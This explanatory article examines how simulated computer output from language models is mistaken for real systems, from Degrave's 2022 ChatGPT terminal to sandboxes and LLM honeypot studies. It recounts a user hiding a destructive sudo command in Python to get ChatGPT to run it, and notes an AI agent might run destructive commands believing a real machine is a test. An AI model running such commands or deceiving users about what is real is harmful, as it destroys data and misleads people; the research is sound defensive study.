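# When AI-generated output is mistaken for a real computer system

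## Simulated terminals, sandboxes and real servers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people encounter one through a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Companies train these models on text that includes computer manuals and recorded command-line sessions, so a model can write something that looks exactly like computer output, such as a list of files, an error message or a reply from a website. Sometimes the output does come from a computer running a command, because many assistants can now run programs. Generated and real output can look the same, and people mistake each for the other.

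A well-known early case dates from the first days of December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the text window where a user types commands to a computer running the Linux operating system. He told it to reply only with what the terminal would show, in a single code block and without explanations, and said he would use curly brackets when he needed to tell it something in plain English. His first command was `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory.

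ChatGPT returned a directory name. Degrave looked around, created a file of jokes and read it back. He then entered a line of Python to compute the first ten prime numbers and got the right answer. The code was very inefficient and took about thirty seconds on his own machine but about ten in the chat. He remarked that this "virtual machine" (a computer that software imitates on another computer) was already faster than his laptop for some purposes. He found no graphics card but seemed to have an internet connection, so he opened a text-only web browser, went to ChatGPT's own address and sent a message to the assistant he found there. This second assistant correctly explained artificial intelligence, and Degrave finished by having it act as a Linux terminal too.

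ChatGPT produced each reply from the text of the conversation so far. It could not run code in December 2022. No disk held the jokes, no Python interpreter ran the line about primes, and nothing went out over the internet. ChatGPT could "read back" the jokes because they appeared earlier in the conversation. The ten seconds were the time it took to write ten numbers, and the second assistant was the same model writing another part. *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, a short note by Simon Willison (2022), described the replies from the imagined web as hallucinated, the usual word for things a model makes up.

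Even people who understood that ChatGPT was imitating a computer could describe it inaccurately. Maddison's headline for a TechRadar news item, *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, is correct, but the article then credits ChatGPT with "going as far as executing Python code". ChatGPT did not execute the code. Execution means that a program runs on a computer and reads or changes its state, which is the files, processes, addresses and settings that a real machine keeps between commands. A correct answer is poor evidence of execution when the question is as familiar as the first ten primes. One sceptical reader of Degrave's post thought the session was close to impossible unless it came from a real Linux machine or Degrave had picked his results very selectively. Others then tried the prompt and got much the same results, with some mistakes.

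### Where a file listing can come from

Suppose a user types `ls`, the command that lists the files in a directory, into a chat window, and the screen shows this:

```
config.json  data.csv
```

The model may simply have written that line. In that case, it is simulated output, which is text or images that a model generates in the form of a system's output with no such system behind them. The model received `ls` with the rest of the conversation and wrote a plausible listing, which the application displayed. No program received the command. If the user now "deletes" `data.csv`, the only change is one more line in the conversation, which the model may or may not take into account later.

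The listing may also come from a sandbox, a real but isolated computer environment in which a provider lets a model run code. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a program. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, picks out the tool calls, runs them and returns the output to the model as a tool result. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code execution tool* gives an example. A request block contains the command `ls -la | head -5`, and a result block with the same ID contains the listing, an empty field for error messages and the return code 0, which by convention means success. The model writes its answer after receiving this result. If the user asks the model to delete `data.csv` and the harness runs the model's command, the file is actually deleted from the sandbox.

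The remaining possibility is that the command runs on the provider's own servers, which run the model, store conversations and manage accounts. The model's side of the exchange could be the same as with the sandbox, a tool call followed by a tool result, but the harness would send the command to a different place. Running `ls` on one of those servers would list the company's files, and a command to delete them could break the service for everybody. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers users this kind of access, which would be a serious security hole.

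Which of these a chat can use depends on what the operator, the company or developer who set up the assistant, has connected to it. Users often can't tell. Operators give their instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. An operator could put Degrave's instructions there, and a visitor would then see what looked like a working terminal, with no sign that the model had been told to simulate one.

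The sandboxes themselves are real, small and disposable. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes its container, the unit in which the code runs, as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", using literally a phrase that Degrave used loosely. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, a newer page for developers, hosted containers run Debian 12, a version of Linux, have no outbound network access unless a developer enables it, and lose their data when they expire. Anthropic gives each container one processor, five gibibytes of memory and no internet connection. Every request gets a new container unless the developer provides the identifier of an earlier one, and each container is permanently removed after thirty days. Until then, any file a model saves there remains, whether or not the conversation mentions it again.

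The real machine may belong to the user. OpenAI also offers a local mode, in which the developer's own software executes the commands and sends the output back. Both modes use the same two record types, `shell_call` for the request and `shell_call_output` for the reply, so a reader cannot tell from the record type whose computer ran the command. Models can also lose track of which machine they are using. Anthropic warns that when a developer connects both its sandbox and a separate machine, Claude "can sometimes use the wrong tool or act as if state is shared". Anthropic recommends adding a paragraph to the system prompt explaining that files and variables do not carry over from one to the other.

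### The server error of January 2025

Around January 2025, a screenshot circulated in which a user had asked ChatGPT to run a command that deletes every file on a Linux machine. The command began with `sudo`, which requests administrator rights. The response was an internal server error, which some people took as proof that the command had run and brought the server down. It is unclear who made the screenshot or whether it is genuine.

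An internal server error (HTTP status code 500) shows that something went wrong on the server's side but little about what. The cause could be an overloaded service or a bug unrelated to the request. The model could also have generated the error message itself, just as it generated the output of Degrave's terminal. A failed command would not normally produce this kind of error. In Anthropic's publicly documented system, for example, a command that fails in the sandbox returns an ordinary tool result with a nonzero return code, and the conversation continues.

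An error message may also be fake, and fake ones have fooled large audiences before. In June 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account whose credits for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, had run out. The post spread quickly, but OpenAI investigated and reported in *Hoax* (2024) that the error message could not have come from its models.

Damage to OpenAI's own servers is the least likely explanation. The company had been running ChatGPT's code in a sandbox since 2023. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes its description of "a sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with temporary disk space, in a session that lasted no longer than the conversation. A successful deletion would have wrecked only that session, and the command probably would have failed anyway. One person who had seen the screenshot hid the same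 command in a Python program and persuaded ChatGPT to run it. `sudo` failed with an error saying that a "no new privileges" setting prevented it from working. A single anonymous trial is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's current statement that commands in its hosted shell do not run with `sudo`.

Many people dismissed the screenshot at the time, some on the mistaken grounds that a language model only generates text and cannot operate a computer. That was a fair description of the ChatGPT that Degrave had used, but by January 2025 ChatGPT had been running Python programs for about a year and a half.

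### The file listings of May 2026

A similar confusion appeared on a hosting company's blog on 9 May 2026. NameOcean's *When AI Assistants Can Execute Your Server Commands* (2026) said that unnamed "security researchers" had got ChatGPT and Claude to run commands on their makers' backend infrastructure, using innocent requests like "run ls on your own server". The replies listed the top-level directories of a Linux system and a file called `.dockerenv`. NameOcean called this a bug with serious implications, and argued that both products are marketed as text generators and were never meant to execute commands.

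The argument about marketing was simply out of date. ChatGPT's sandbox was almost three years old. In January 2026 Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, reported that ChatGPT could run commands directly in Bash, the standard Linux command language, where previously it had needed to go through Python. He checked with a free account and found the same there. Claude had been able to run code in what Willison called a "server-side sandbox" since September 2025, and Anthropic advertised the feature: *Claude can now create and edit files*, its announcement, speaks of "a private computer environment" in which Claude can write code and run programs. A file listing in answer to a request for a file listing is this feature doing its job. (NameOcean's surprise is easier to forgive in the case of ChatGPT. Willison complained in January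 that he could find no documentation of the upgrade anywhere.)

The `.dockerenv` file also suggests a sandbox. Docker, a common program for creating containers, leaves this file inside the ones it creates, so the file would be expected in a sandbox of this type. It could also appear on the provider's own servers, since companies run much of their ordinary software in containers too, but it gives no reason to favor that explanation.

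So if the commands ran at all, they very probably ran in the sandboxes. But NameOcean published no tool calls or tool results to show that they ran, and did not state which plans or settings the researchers had used. The settings matter because the feature is not always on. According to Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude*, users of the Free, Pro and Max plans have had to switch it on, while Team and Enterprise customers got it by default. With the feature off, Claude could still have written a convincing listing, including `.dockerenv`, from its training alone. Any particular listing in the story could therefore have come from a sandbox or been generated text.

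The case for the backend is much weaker than either of the other two. Supporting it would require evidence such as another customer's data, a working password, or a change to something outside the container. NameOcean discusses stolen data, attackers gaining extra privileges, and escapes from the container, but only as possibilities, and reports no actual cases. However, the assurances of isolation come from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, and a listing from inside a sandbox cannot confirm them.

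The phrase "your own server" adds to the confusion because it is ambiguous. A provider's sandbox runs on computers that the provider controls, so in one sense the commands did reach the company's servers. A sandbox can also contain details that, out of context, look like leaked company secrets. When Willison had ChatGPT explore its container in January 2026, it reported the address of a proxy on an internal OpenAI domain, along with a user name and a masked password. Willison thought the container, which could not make outbound requests, fetched software packages through this proxy.

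### Two opposite errors

One error is to mistake a simulation for a real system. People make this error if they believe that ChatGPT computed Degrave's primes, or if they take an error message that the model, or a prankster, may have written as proof that a server has failed. NameOcean's claim is a related case. The machine was probably real, but probably not the one the company had in mind.

The other error is to mistake a real system for a simulation. The people who insisted in 2025 that ChatGPT could only generate text made this error, and they were lucky that the system was a disposable sandbox. The same belief is riskier now because, by August 2026, paying subscribers could use a version of ChatGPT called Work, whose desktop form opens files and runs programs on the user's own computer. Someone who runs a destructive command there, believing it is role-play, can lose real files. An AI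 agent can make the same mistake if it has been told, or has concluded, that a real machine is part of a test.

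## How a language model imitates a computer, and where the imitation fails

A language model could produce Degrave's terminal without a real computer behind it because it can treat a command-line session as a document to continue. The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written `P(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1})`. Software then picks one of these tokens, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

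Degrave's first command was `pwd`. When a model has been told to act as a Linux terminal, nearly all the probability for the first token of its reply to this command goes to a slash, because full directory names on Linux begin with one. A likely continuation is `home`, then something like `user`. The model produces `/home/user` because lines like it are common in its training data, not because it has looked up a directory.

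Companies can also train a model specifically to imitate a computer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that the Chinese company Alibaba built to predict what a computer environment would return. The training data came from more than ten million recorded interactions, including public recordings of terminal sessions and sessions on the team's own machines. One sample prompt tells the model to simulate a computer that is short of disk space. A large software package should download normally, then fail during unpacking with the error "No space left on device". The command that reports disk usage should then show a full disk, so a user would see a detailed and believable failure even though there is no real disk.

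### The transcript is the only state

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real machine by a rule that takes the current state `s_t` and a command `a_t` and produces a new state `s_{t+1}` and an output `o_{t+1}`. A language model in the machine's place has no stored state to update. It takes a description of the system, the earlier commands and outputs, and the new command, and produces only an output.

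Their example is a deleted file. The command `rm report.txt` deletes the file and normally prints nothing. If the user then runs `cat report.txt` to print the file's contents, a real machine prints an error. To reproduce that error, a model has to infer from the `rm` command that the file is gone, perhaps many commands later and while the file's old contents still appear earlier in the conversation.

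The model reconstructs the state each time, and the reconstructions can differ. On 4 December 2022, a user testing ChatGPT as a terminal put the letters A, X, T and H into four files called `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. When asked for the contents of all four in alphabetical order, ChatGPT correctly gave A, H, T, X. When asked for the files in a different order with some repeated, it mixed up their names with their contents, printing "AA", "CT", "B" and "HD" twice. It then answered the original question correctly again. A file damaged by a disk fault would be unlikely to return to normal two commands later.

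The imitation can also fail in long sessions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a session exceeds the window, the application has to drop or shorten the earlier lines, and a file that existed only in those lines is lost.

### What different commands demand

Much of what a terminal prints is boilerplate. A successful `mkdir`, which creates a directory, prints nothing, and a mistyped command produces "command not found". The wording hardly changes from one machine to another, so a model can usually reproduce it. A model can usually repeat earlier text easily too, as with Degrave's file of jokes. In replies that mostly repeated the request, the Qwen Team counted only 5 to 10 percent of the text towards training, reasoning that such replies taught the model little.

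Exact computation is harder to imitate. In the session of December 2022, ChatGPT added 5 and 7 correctly. It also replaced every "h" with "g" in a small program, simulated compiling it, and printed "go go" where the original had printed "ho ho". But it counted ten bytes in a file that should have held nine, and a short loop that should have printed 6, 4 and 3 printed 5, 4 and 3. The user ran the loop again and got the same wrong answer. The first wrong answer was already in the transcript, which made the model likely to repeat it, so rerunning a command in the same conversation is a poor check. Newer models calculate far better, but some results are still very hard to produce without running code. A cryptographic hash (a long checksum of a file), for example, takes thousands of exact steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the whole result.

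A language model cannot work out facts about a particular machine, such as its network address, the time on its clock or the number of a running process. If the fact is in the prompt or the conversation, the model can copy it, and otherwise it can only invent one. The Qwen Team allowed for this when they scored simulated output against real output. A computed value or the contents of a file had to match exactly if the session determined them. The version of a program already on the machine only had to be plausible, and a process number only had to have the right format and lie in the right range.

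Even under these fairly forgiving rules, the best model in the Qwen Team's terminal test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 59.18 out of 100, and the team's own larger model scored 57.73. Another language model graded each output on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy. The scores are averages of those grades, not percentages of correct outputs. The separate grades are more informative. When Long and colleagues ran the same test on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 66.2 for format but only 41.7 for factual accuracy. A simulated terminal is more likely to look right than to be accurate, so people who judge it by appearance can be misled.

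An older test gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *LLMHoney*, Malhotra (2025) gave thirteen models 138 Linux commands and compared each reply with a real shell's output. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, scoring 0.71 out of 1 on a measure of matching characters but only 0.25 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences. The rate of hallucinated replies ranged from 5.8 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 25.9 percent for a small version of Google's Gemma.

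I would not rely on these numbers. Eleven of the thirteen models were very small by current standards, and text-matching measures penalize a reply for naming a file that could exist but differs from the one in the real output. The measures also give conflicting results. A small DeepSeek model shared almost no word sequences with the real outputs (0.001) but had one of the lower hallucination rates (8.6 percent).

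### Three commands that must agree

A single invented address is harmless to the illusion, since nobody outside can know what the address should have been. Trouble starts when a later output depends on it. Here is a made-up session in which a user asks a simulated machine for its address, its routes to other networks and the neighbors it has recently contacted (some details left out):

```
$ ip -4 addr show eth0
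inet 192.168.1.24/24
$ ip route
default via 10.0.2.2 dev eth0
10.0.2.0/24 dev eth0 proto kernel src 10.0.2.15
$ ip neigh
192.168.1.1 dev eth0 REACHABLE
```

The first output gives the network connection `eth0` the address 192.168.1.24. The second contradicts this by showing `eth0` sending traffic from 10.0.2.15. The third output is consistent with the first but not with the second.

Each output is plausible on its own. Addresses beginning 10.0.2 are the defaults in VirtualBox, a popular program for running virtual machines, so they appear in many tutorials and a model is likely to produce them. On a real machine, Linux normally creates the route when it assigns the address, and both commands read from the same records, so their outputs could disagree only if something changed the settings between the two commands.

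A model can avoid the mistake by using the address already in the transcript, and it often will, but it has to do so every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a session has a 0.9 probability of agreeing with everything before it, independently of the other steps. The chance that twenty steps all agree is then 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. At 0.99 per step, it would be about 0.82. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong address can lead to several more, but a small error rate still matters a great deal in a long session.

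### What ReconPotBench measured

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sessions of this kind in *ReconPotBench*, with a focus on honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. Intruders usually begin by looking around, so a honeypot run by a language model has to give believable answers to a series of probing commands.

The test has 1,032 sequences of three commands, divided equally among eight subjects such as open ports, routing and DNS (the system that turns website names into addresses). The first command checks the network, the second related software and the third hardware. One sequence checks a wireless connection's addresses, then its settings and then its driver. The researchers wrote the first commands themselves, had GPT-5.4 write the other two and reviewed the results. They then ran all the commands on a physical Linux computer to collect reference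 outputs.

They tested 23 language-model setups and Cowrie, an established honeypot that answers from scripts and a fake file system. The models saw their own earlier replies but never the reference outputs. GPT-5.4-mini acted as judge. It marked each output as authentic or not by comparison with the reference, marked each sequence as consistent or not, and rated from 0 to 5 how useful the sequence would be to an attacker. Some of the results:

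| System | Authentic, 1st command | 2nd | 3rd | Average | Consistent | Usefulness (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
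| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.56 |

No system scored above 0.30 for average authenticity. The language models scored between 0.07 and 0.21 for consistency, while Cowrie scored 0.45. Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably improve consistency. Of three sizes of Qwen3 tested with and without reasoning, one became much less consistent with it, one became very slightly more consistent, and one did not change.

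Cowrie's lead in consistency is less impressive given that it supports a limited set of commands and had the lowest usefulness score of all. A system that reveals little information has few chances to contradict itself. This may also explain why SecGPT-1.5B, a small model whose outputs were seldom authentic, was the most consistent of the language models.

Wang and colleagues' results by subject for Sonnet 4.6 fit the made-up session above. Consistency was 0.30 when the commands matched connections to the programs using them, 0.18 for open ports, 0.03 for routing, 0.02 for DNS and 0.01 for the table of neighboring machines. The model can often copy a port number from the transcript, but routes and neighbors have to fit the machine's addresses according to rules that the transcript does not state.

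Sonnet 4.6's authenticity score fell from 0.36 on the first command to 0.19 on the third, although for connection states it rose from 0.26 to 0.35. The third command always asks about hardware, which may be harder to guess, so the test cannot separate the effect of session length from that of question type.

The scores may also understate what the models can do. The prompt told them to imitate a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, but did not describe the computer that supplied the reference outputs. The judge was supposed to look at the meaning, type and form of the output and ignore exact wording. Even so, a real computer with different hardware and running different services would probably have lost marks too. An authenticity score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that a person would recognize 70 percent of the outputs as fake.

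The consistency scores have a similar problem. Because the commands were fixed in advance, a model might invent a connection called `eth0` and then be asked about `wlan0`. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the real computer's own sequences the judge would have passed, which would have shown how high a score was possible.

The judge seems reasonably reliable. Two graduate researchers checked 416 of Sonnet 4.6's sequences and agreed with the judge on 91 percent of the authenticity marks and 97 percent of the consistency marks. The second figure somewhat overstates the judge's reliability, because Sonnet 4.6 failed on consistency so often that a judge that failed every sequence would also have agreed with the researchers most of the time. Nobody checked the judge's marks on the other models' outputs.

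Every model got the same prompt, and none had a separate record of the simulated computer's state. The results are for language models working from the transcript alone, and a different design might do much better.

### Keeping a record outside the model

Malhotra's honeypot keeps a virtual file system for the language model to draw on, so a file an intruder creates should still be there later. It answers common commands from a stored dictionary and uses the model only for less common ones. Malhotra reports that the model's replies stayed consistent with the known files and users, but the 138-command test scored single replies rather than whole sessions.

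Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, builds a reference book from recordings of a real environment and keeps a separate record of the current session. For each command, the model proposes an output and a list of changes to the state, and ordinary software checks the changes before saving them. On the terminal test, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 55.76 to 65.42. Surprisingly, removing the stored state lowered the score by only about one point, which is within the range of chance. The recorded examples helped more. A stored state should help most when the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, but this test supplies the real transcript before each prediction.

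A second experiment let the mistakes build up. An AI agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with a language model simulating the game. When the model had a plain prompt, the agent completed 97 percent of its tasks. Long and colleagues then replayed the same moves in the real game, and only 3 percent of the tasks succeeded.

In one case the agent used the command `put`, which the real game does not accept. The model's output described a tissue box as now in its place, and its later output was consistent with that. A simulation can therefore be consistent but still differ from the real game. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88 percent of the tasks in the simulation and 85 percent on replay. The comparison does not show how much of this result came from the stored state and how much from better knowledge of the game's commands.

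*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) had five language models imitate sixteen web applications, each with a full written specification of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. The imitation was good under these conditions. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.5 percent of the tests that a real version of the application should pass, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, passed 71.2 percent.

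The researchers then tried to save money by leaving out the earlier requests whenever a second model classified them as unnecessary. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate dropped from 0.97 to 0.61. The classifications were evidently often wrong, and without the earlier requests, Gemini had no record of what they had changed.

A specification also limits how much the model has to make up. Vero and colleagues note that a model fills in missing details during the session, so two independent runs of a loosely described Linux machine may have different directories and programs. A real machine would show the same ones unless somebody had changed them. Differences between fresh conversations are therefore a warning sign, though they can also occur when a provider creates a new sandbox for each conversation. Matching results are weaker evidence of a real machine than they seem, because a model may well give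 the same textbook answer, such as `/home/user`, every time.

Vero and colleagues also had AI hacking agents attack the simulated applications and told them to report any suspected honeypot. On average, the agents identified the simulations in 24 percent of runs, and they recognized simple scripted versions far more often. The scripted versions were consistent but evidently offered too little content to be convincing. When the agents did catch a simulation, they commonly cited replies that conflicted with earlier requests. They also cited the response time, which was typically between 3 and 14 seconds depending on the model, very slow for a simple web request.

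## Whether people can tell generated systems from real ones

Most of the evidence on whether people can spot a simulated computer comes from research on honeypots, whose designers have reason to measure how often intruders mistake them for real machines. Language models interest these designers because a model can respond to almost any command. A simulated shell is also safer than a real machine used as bait, because no command runs and so an intruder cannot use one to reach the rest of the network.

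Tests on people are rare and small. *LLM in the Shell* (2024) describes an early test of shelLM, a simulated Linux shell. Twelve participants judged its output, but they knew it was a decoy, so they could say whether the output looked right but not whether it would have fooled them. In the SBASH project (2025), nine users rated the realism of a simulated shell after using it for five minutes. Its slowness and missing key functions revealed that it was simulated.

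### Eighty-nine people and a wallet key

The shelLM researchers later ran a much better experiment, reported in *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 89 people from a university computer security class that also runs online and draws students from around the world. A web page connected each person at random to either a real Ubuntu Linux machine or shelLM. shelLM ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, with some extra training for the task.

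The participants had to steal the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being detected. The researchers had warned them that the system might be a honeypot but had not mentioned language models. When participants finished, the page hid the terminal so they could not run any more commands. They then answered a survey about what they thought they had been using, how sure they were, and why.

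| System | Said "honeypot" | Said "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu | 30 (65.2%) | 16 (34.8%) | 46 |
| shelLM | 30 (69.8%) | 13 (30.2%) | 43 |

In this experiment, 46 of the 89 participants (52 percent) correctly identified whether they were using a real system or the simulation, shelLM, which is about what guessing would achieve. The usual summary, that about 30 percent of people mistook the simulation for a real system, is misleading because it leaves out the answers from people on the real machine. About 70 percent of the people using shelLM said that it was a honeypot, but so did 65 percent of those on the real machine. Of the 60 participants who gave that answer, half were using shelLM.

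The study could easily have missed a modest ability to detect the simulation. The two groups differed by 4.5 percentage points in the direction expected if people could tell the difference, but the groups were so small that a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to +24 points. Many participants also had little confidence in their answers, with roughly 30 percent in each group choosing the midpoint of a scale from "definitely a real system" to "definitely a honeypot".

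Sladić and colleagues think that the warning and the setting made people too suspicious. They guess that without this suspicion, the share saying "real" would be closer to 50 percent, and somewhat higher for Ubuntu than for shelLM because some of shelLM's replies were obviously wrong. They admit that this would be hard to check, because even an experiment that never mentioned honeypots could make people suspicious in other ways.

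The survey also failed to separate whether a machine was staged from whether there was a machine at all. A honeypot can be a real computer with bait on it, and the Ubuntu machine was close to that, since the researchers had set it up for strangers to rob. A participant who called it a honeypot was wrong according to the table but had arguably noticed something true.

### What people noticed

The participants' reasons show the same confusion. Some called the real machine a honeypot because it had many files with tempting names, or because the key was too easy to find. These are good reasons to suspect a trap, but they aren't evidence of whether a language model wrote the output. Another participant complained that some commands were missing, which can happen on a real machine too.

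The complaints about shelLM were more relevant. One person said some commands worked only sometimes. Another could not set an alias, a user's own short name for a longer command, and a third got only part of the expected list from `ps`, which shows running processes. An alias is a particularly good test because the shell has to store it and apply it to later commands. Simulated shells scored badly on this kind of consistency in *ReconPotBench*.

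Those who took shelLM for a real system mostly said that nothing had seemed strange. One had tried many commands and found the results normal. Their belief seems to have rested on not finding a fault, so it was only as good as the commands they happened to try. Stealing a key mainly requires listing directories and reading files, and a model can do a fair imitation of both. (The paper quotes only a few answers of each kind and gives no counts, so it is impossible to say which clues were common.)

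The same simulation did much better in an automated test. Sladić and colleagues wrote twelve checks for shelLM, covering tasks such as creating files, moving between directories, handling invalid commands, and resisting attempts to make the model stop pretending. The version with extra training passed eleven of the twelve in one continuous session and all twelve when each check ran in a fresh session. Ordinary GPT-3.5 passed only seven, and most of its failures were on checks designed to expose it as a language model.

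Each check tested for an expected piece of text, a suitable length, or agreement between several replies. A person exploring freely can ask for things nobody thought to include, such as an alias. But the participants didn't know they might be dealing with a language model, so they had little reason to try the approach that had exposed ordinary GPT-3.5.

The researchers also put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025, with "admin" as both username and password. They recorded 2,825 sessions, of which 151 were usable, and reported correct output for 98.91 percent of 276 commands. That accuracy is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of whether shelLM can deceive people, because all but one of the 151 sessions were automated. Many of the commands came from a version of Mirai, a program that takes over computers and sends each one a prepared batch of commands.

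According to the paper's breakdown, the 276 commands do not include the seven from the only human attacker. That person ran `ifconfig`, `top`, `history` and a few other commands, apparently to inspect the system, and shelLM responded correctly to six of the seven. There was no survey at the end, so we don't know whether the incorrect response revealed that the system was generated.

### A desktop drawn frame by frame

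A graphical desktop seems harder to fake than a terminal, because every mouse movement has to change the picture in the right place. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) built NeuralOS, which imitates a simple Ubuntu desktop with four applications and has no operating system running underneath. It generates each screen image, or frame, from the user's input and the frames before it.

The system assigns probabilities to possible next frames, much as a language model does to possible next tokens. The probability of a frame is `P(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1}, a_1, ..., a_t)`, where `x_t` is the frame and `a_t` is the user's input at step `t`. The input consists of the cursor's position, whether a mouse button is down, and which keys the user has pressed or released.

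Two neural networks generate each frame. The larger one, a recurrent network, reads the latest input and the previous frame and updates an internal memory of fixed size. This memory has to hold anything that isn't visible, such as a window hidden behind another or a double-click on an application that hasn't opened yet. The smaller network is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It uses the memory and a map of the cursor's position to draw the next frame, which goes back into the recurrent network.

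The training data came from recordings of real Ubuntu desktops. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 2,000 of them, and software that moved the mouse and pressed keys at random made another 120,000. The random recordings were necessary because the agent moved the cursor to a window's close button only when it was going to click. A model trained on the agent's recordings alone therefore learned to close the window as the cursor approached the button.

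NeuralOS can also simulate a program that was never installed on the computers used for its training recordings. Rivard and colleagues pasted an icon for the 1990s shooting game Doom onto desktop screenshots, added double-clicks on it, and spliced in recorded gameplay. After training on these fabricated sessions, NeuralOS could open Doom, respond to the player's controls and return to the desktop. Seeing a program open and respond on a generated desktop is therefore not evidence that the program is installed.

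### Watching a desktop and using one

Rivard and colleagues tested how convincing the NeuralOS desktop was by showing people pairs of videos side by side and asking them to pick the real one. One video in each pair came from NeuralOS and the other from a real Ubuntu desktop, and both followed the same sequence of user actions. The clips lasted 10 to 60 seconds. Each person judged 30 pairs in their original form and 30 with the bottom 40 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, cropped off.

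When people saw the full picture, they did slightly better than chance on the short clips, picking the real desktop 55 percent of the time at 20 seconds. With the strip removed, they were close to chance. The researchers cropped the strip because it contained a free disk space counter whose digits tended to flicker in the generated videos. The near-chance result therefore applies to NeuralOS with one of its known flaws hidden.

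This design avoids the main weakness of the wallet experiment. Someone who suspects everything still has to choose one of the two videos, so general suspicion cannot raise or lower the score. However, the paper does not report how many people took part, which makes the 55 percent score hard to interpret. At any one clip length, it would take nearly 400 judgments for 55 percent to differ from chance at the usual 5 percent significance level.

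More importantly, the participants only watched and did not use the system themselves. Most of the time on a desktop, only the cursor moves, and NeuralOS is very good at showing this, placing the cursor within about two pixels of the right spot. It did much worse when the screen changed substantially, such as when a menu or window opened. Rivard and colleagues sorted these changes into 73 types, and NeuralOS produced the right type 37.7 percent of the time. Some mismatches were harmless differences in timing, but a person clicking around would see many more of these changes than a person watching somebody else's cursor for 20 seconds.

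Someone fooled by a video of the NeuralOS desktop could still detect the fake by typing a word in its terminal, because NeuralOS does not reliably show the characters a user types there.

The researchers also tested whether the desktop keeps a new folder. They created one, closed the window, and reopened it after 64, 128 or 256 frames (about 4 to 17 seconds at the recordings' speed). The folder was still there in 52, 60 and 62 percent of cases. When they had not created a folder, the system wrongly showed one at most 3 percent of the time, so it clearly retained some information. But a real computer does not lose four in ten new folders within seconds, so anyone who repeated the test a few times would notice.

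Speed also matters to a user. The first version of NeuralOS produced 1.8 frames per second on a high-end graphics processor, which would have felt broken to anyone using it. The later version reaches 18. Someone watching a recording might not notice the delay, because the recording can play at normal speed however long the frames took to generate.

Some systems generate a desktop by having a model write code for each screen, which a browser or similar software displays, instead of having the model draw every pixel. Google's Gemini OS works this way, as does a different system called NeuralOS, from the company Lambda. Rivard and colleagues found that this approach works well for ordinary buttons and panels but not for games. The text on such a screen would be as sharp as on any web page, so visual flaws would be less help in spotting a generated desktop, even though the files in its windows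 could still be invented.

### Why invented output is believable

The instructions given to the models in VelLMes indicate what its designers thought would make a simulation convincing. Besides shelLM, VelLMes includes a simulated MySQL database, whose model is instructed not to write in sentences, to reject invalid commands as the real program would, to avoid generic names in its tables, and to end every reply with the prompt `mysql>`. A simulated mail server has to give its messages detailed headers. Ordinary software around the models can also release output line by line at set intervals, because some real programs print their results gradually.

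People have had good reason to trust output that has the form of a real system's. Until recently, text in a fixed-width font with a prompt at the end nearly always came from a program, because faking more than a few lines by hand was tedious. A file size of 48,213 bytes or a time given to the second also looks like a measurement, since a person making up a figure would probably choose a rounder one, but a language model can produce either kind just as easily.

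Error messages may be especially persuasive. People expect a faker to claim success, so "Permission denied" looks like it came from a system the faker doesn't control. Replies that closely fit the command may be persuasive for the same reason. A model can report a problem on line 12 of a file when all it has is the file's name from the user's message, and the user may naturally assume that a program read the file up to that line.

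These explanations are plausible, but neither *VelLMes* nor *NeuralOS* tested them. The cropped strip in the NeuralOS videos comes closest to testing a single cue. An exact number there counted against the simulation because it kept changing, but it would have looked fine in a still image. A screenshot of a generated desktop hides the flicker, the delays and the forgotten folders. A terminal screenshot, like the one of ChatGPT's supposed server error in January 2025, also hides faults, since the viewer can't run a second command.

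Psychologists describe two tendencies that could each lead someone to accept a fake log. The "machine heuristic" is treating output from a machine as more objective than the same information from a person, so the log could seem more trustworthy. "Automation bias" is going along with an automated system without checking it properly, sometimes despite contrary evidence, so the person might not look for a second source.

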